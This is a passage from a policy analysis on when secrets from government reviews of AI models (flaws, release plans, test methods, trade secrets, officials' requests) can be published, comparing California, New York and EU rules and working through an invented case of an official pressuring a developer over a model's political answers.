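Information about a bank's weaknesses mostly becomes less sensitive as the bank recovers. Not all the secrets in an AI review become less sensitive in this way, so a single publication date would be too early for some and later than necessary for others.

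| Secret | What ends the danger | Reasonable time to publish |
|---|---|---|
| An official's request to a developer | Usually nothing to wait for | Within weeks, with any dangerous detail removed |
| Release plans | The launch | At launch, or when the developer cancels |
| An exploitable flaw | A fix that most users have installed | Soon after the fix |
| Test methods | Replacement of the test | When reviewers retire it |
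| Trade secrets | Rivals' discovery of the same methods | After a few years, if the developer cannot justify longer |
| Knowledge that helps build weapons | Possibly nothing | No fixed date; a cleared reviewer reads it instead |

Release plans are the simplest case because the launch makes them public anyway. Before then, anyone who knew that reviewers had delayed a major model could trade on that information. Protect Democracy noted in September that two leading developers were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public.

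Disclosing flaws requires more care. A developer can describe an ordinary bug soon after repairing it, but a jailbreak may work on several companies' models, and the others may still be vulnerable after the first developer's repair. The publication date should depend on the last important repair, and someone other than the official who wants secrecy should decide when that repair is complete. Flaws found in other companies' software raise the same problem on a larger scale, because many users install updates late.

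Officials could immediately publish the kinds of ability they test for and withhold the test questions until they replace them. Questions about making a pathogen should stay secret even after they are replaced.

Trade secrets are hard to handle because the developer knows best how long they matter and has a strong incentive to exaggerate. The Congressional Research Service notes that companies in the review may face questions about their models' architecture and training data, and that collecting the answers in one place would attract hackers. An overseer could reduce this risk by keeping copies of only what it needs.

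Officials' requests are the least dangerous of these records to release, and an agency could withhold any detail that revealed a model's weakness. In June, Commerce could have announced that it was restricting two models because of a jailbreak, and named the export rule it was using, without revealing how the jailbreak worked.

### Confidentiality in California, New York and the European Union

Other governments have passed laws on what AI developers may keep secret. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. They may black out trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must describe what they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24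 hours if people are in imminent danger.

California exempts incident reports from its public records law. From 2027, the emergency office must instead give the legislature and governor a yearly summary that leaves out companies' names. The summary is a form of delayed disclosure, but readers could not use it to learn how the state had treated a particular company.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report incidents within 72 hours. It creates an office to oversee them within the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator. That department has itself been accused of informal pressure. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) the Supreme Court unanimously allowed the National Rifle Association to pursue a claim that the department's former head had coerced insurers into dropping it because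 of its views on guns. Part of the claim was that, in a private meeting, she offered one insurer leniency over unrelated violations.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents without undue delay. Officials must protect trade secrets and source code, and may ask only for information they strictly need. A developer under informal pressure can cite that limit to refuse broader requests. The Act sets no date for making the files public. Under the EU's general law on access to documents, most exceptions to disclosure end after 30 years, but the one for commercial interests can continue.

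All three laws specify what companies must tell officials, but none requires officials to log what they ask of companies. The closest equivalent is a separate European Commission rule that requires its managers to publish their meetings with lobbyists. But the rule exempts meetings that are part of an administrative procedure, and that exemption would probably cover talks with a developer whose model the Commission was investigating.

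### An invented case: a request about politics

Suppose a developer has submitted a model for the federal review. On day 20 an official at the Office of the National Cyber Director phones the company's head of policy. The official says that the hacking tests are going well, but that colleagues find the model "unfair" about the president's tariffs and it would be good to settle that before the review closes. Two days later the developer edits the instructions the model receives before every conversation. On day 27 the official emails the developer a list of approved partners.

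The James Madison Institute raised a similar danger when it imagined officials telling a developer to "explain why your model disagrees with federal policy". The White House has also warned of this danger. In a post quoted by the law firm King & Spalding, it said that it was not overseeing AI models because such overreach would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

**Written records.** The order does not require the official to write anything down about the call. The Federal Records Act requires agencies to document their decisions adequately, but the official could say that the call involved no decision. The day 27 email mentions only partners, and in the index for the lawsuit it would look like the other 28.

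No contact log exists today. Under the JAWBONE Act, the office would have to report even a polite request about a model's political answers, but the official could avoid this by treating the whole review as classified. If the office did report the request, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which also advises on the framework, would write the public summary.

**Delayed publication** would not reveal the request because there is no document to publish. If the official had sent the request in a classified email, the email would normally be declassified automatically after 25 years, in 2051.

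A user might notice that the model now described tariffs more favorably, but would have no reason to suspect the cyber director's office. A reporter who did suspect it could file a FOIA request for the office's emails with the developer, but would probably receive another index of withheld records.

The caller's office has no inspector general. If the caller worked at Commerce instead, the department's inspector general could examine phone records, question the official and ask who the "colleagues" were, and the secretary could not intervene. If the caller worked at the NSA, the defense secretary might be able to stop the Defense Department's inspector general on intelligence grounds, even though the subject was tariffs.

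A committee chair in Congress could subpoena the office, but a ranking member could only write to it or ask the Government Accountability Office for a review, because the special access under export law would not apply. Neither would know about the call unless the developer told them.

The developer could sue under the First Amendment, citing *Vullo* to argue that an official who could delay its product had implied a threat. The government might reply that the official was discussing federal contracts, since a 2025 order tells agencies to buy only language models that meet its standard of "ideological neutrality". A developer in the middle of a launch may prefer to change a few sentences about tariffs rather than sue.

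Banking rules barred the Chicago bank from publishing the FDIC's letter, but no general rule stops an AI developer from describing an unclassified phone call. The framework might contain such a rule, since the order mentions "nondisclosure requirements" without specifying who they apply to.

The change to the model also leaves evidence. An investigator with the versions from day 19 and day 23 could ask each the same 500 political questions, measure the difference, and read the edited instructions. If the answers shifted only on subjects that the White House cared about, the developer would have to explain why. The test could not show that the official had asked for the change, because the developer might have made it independently. The investigator would need the head of policy's notes of the call to show that.
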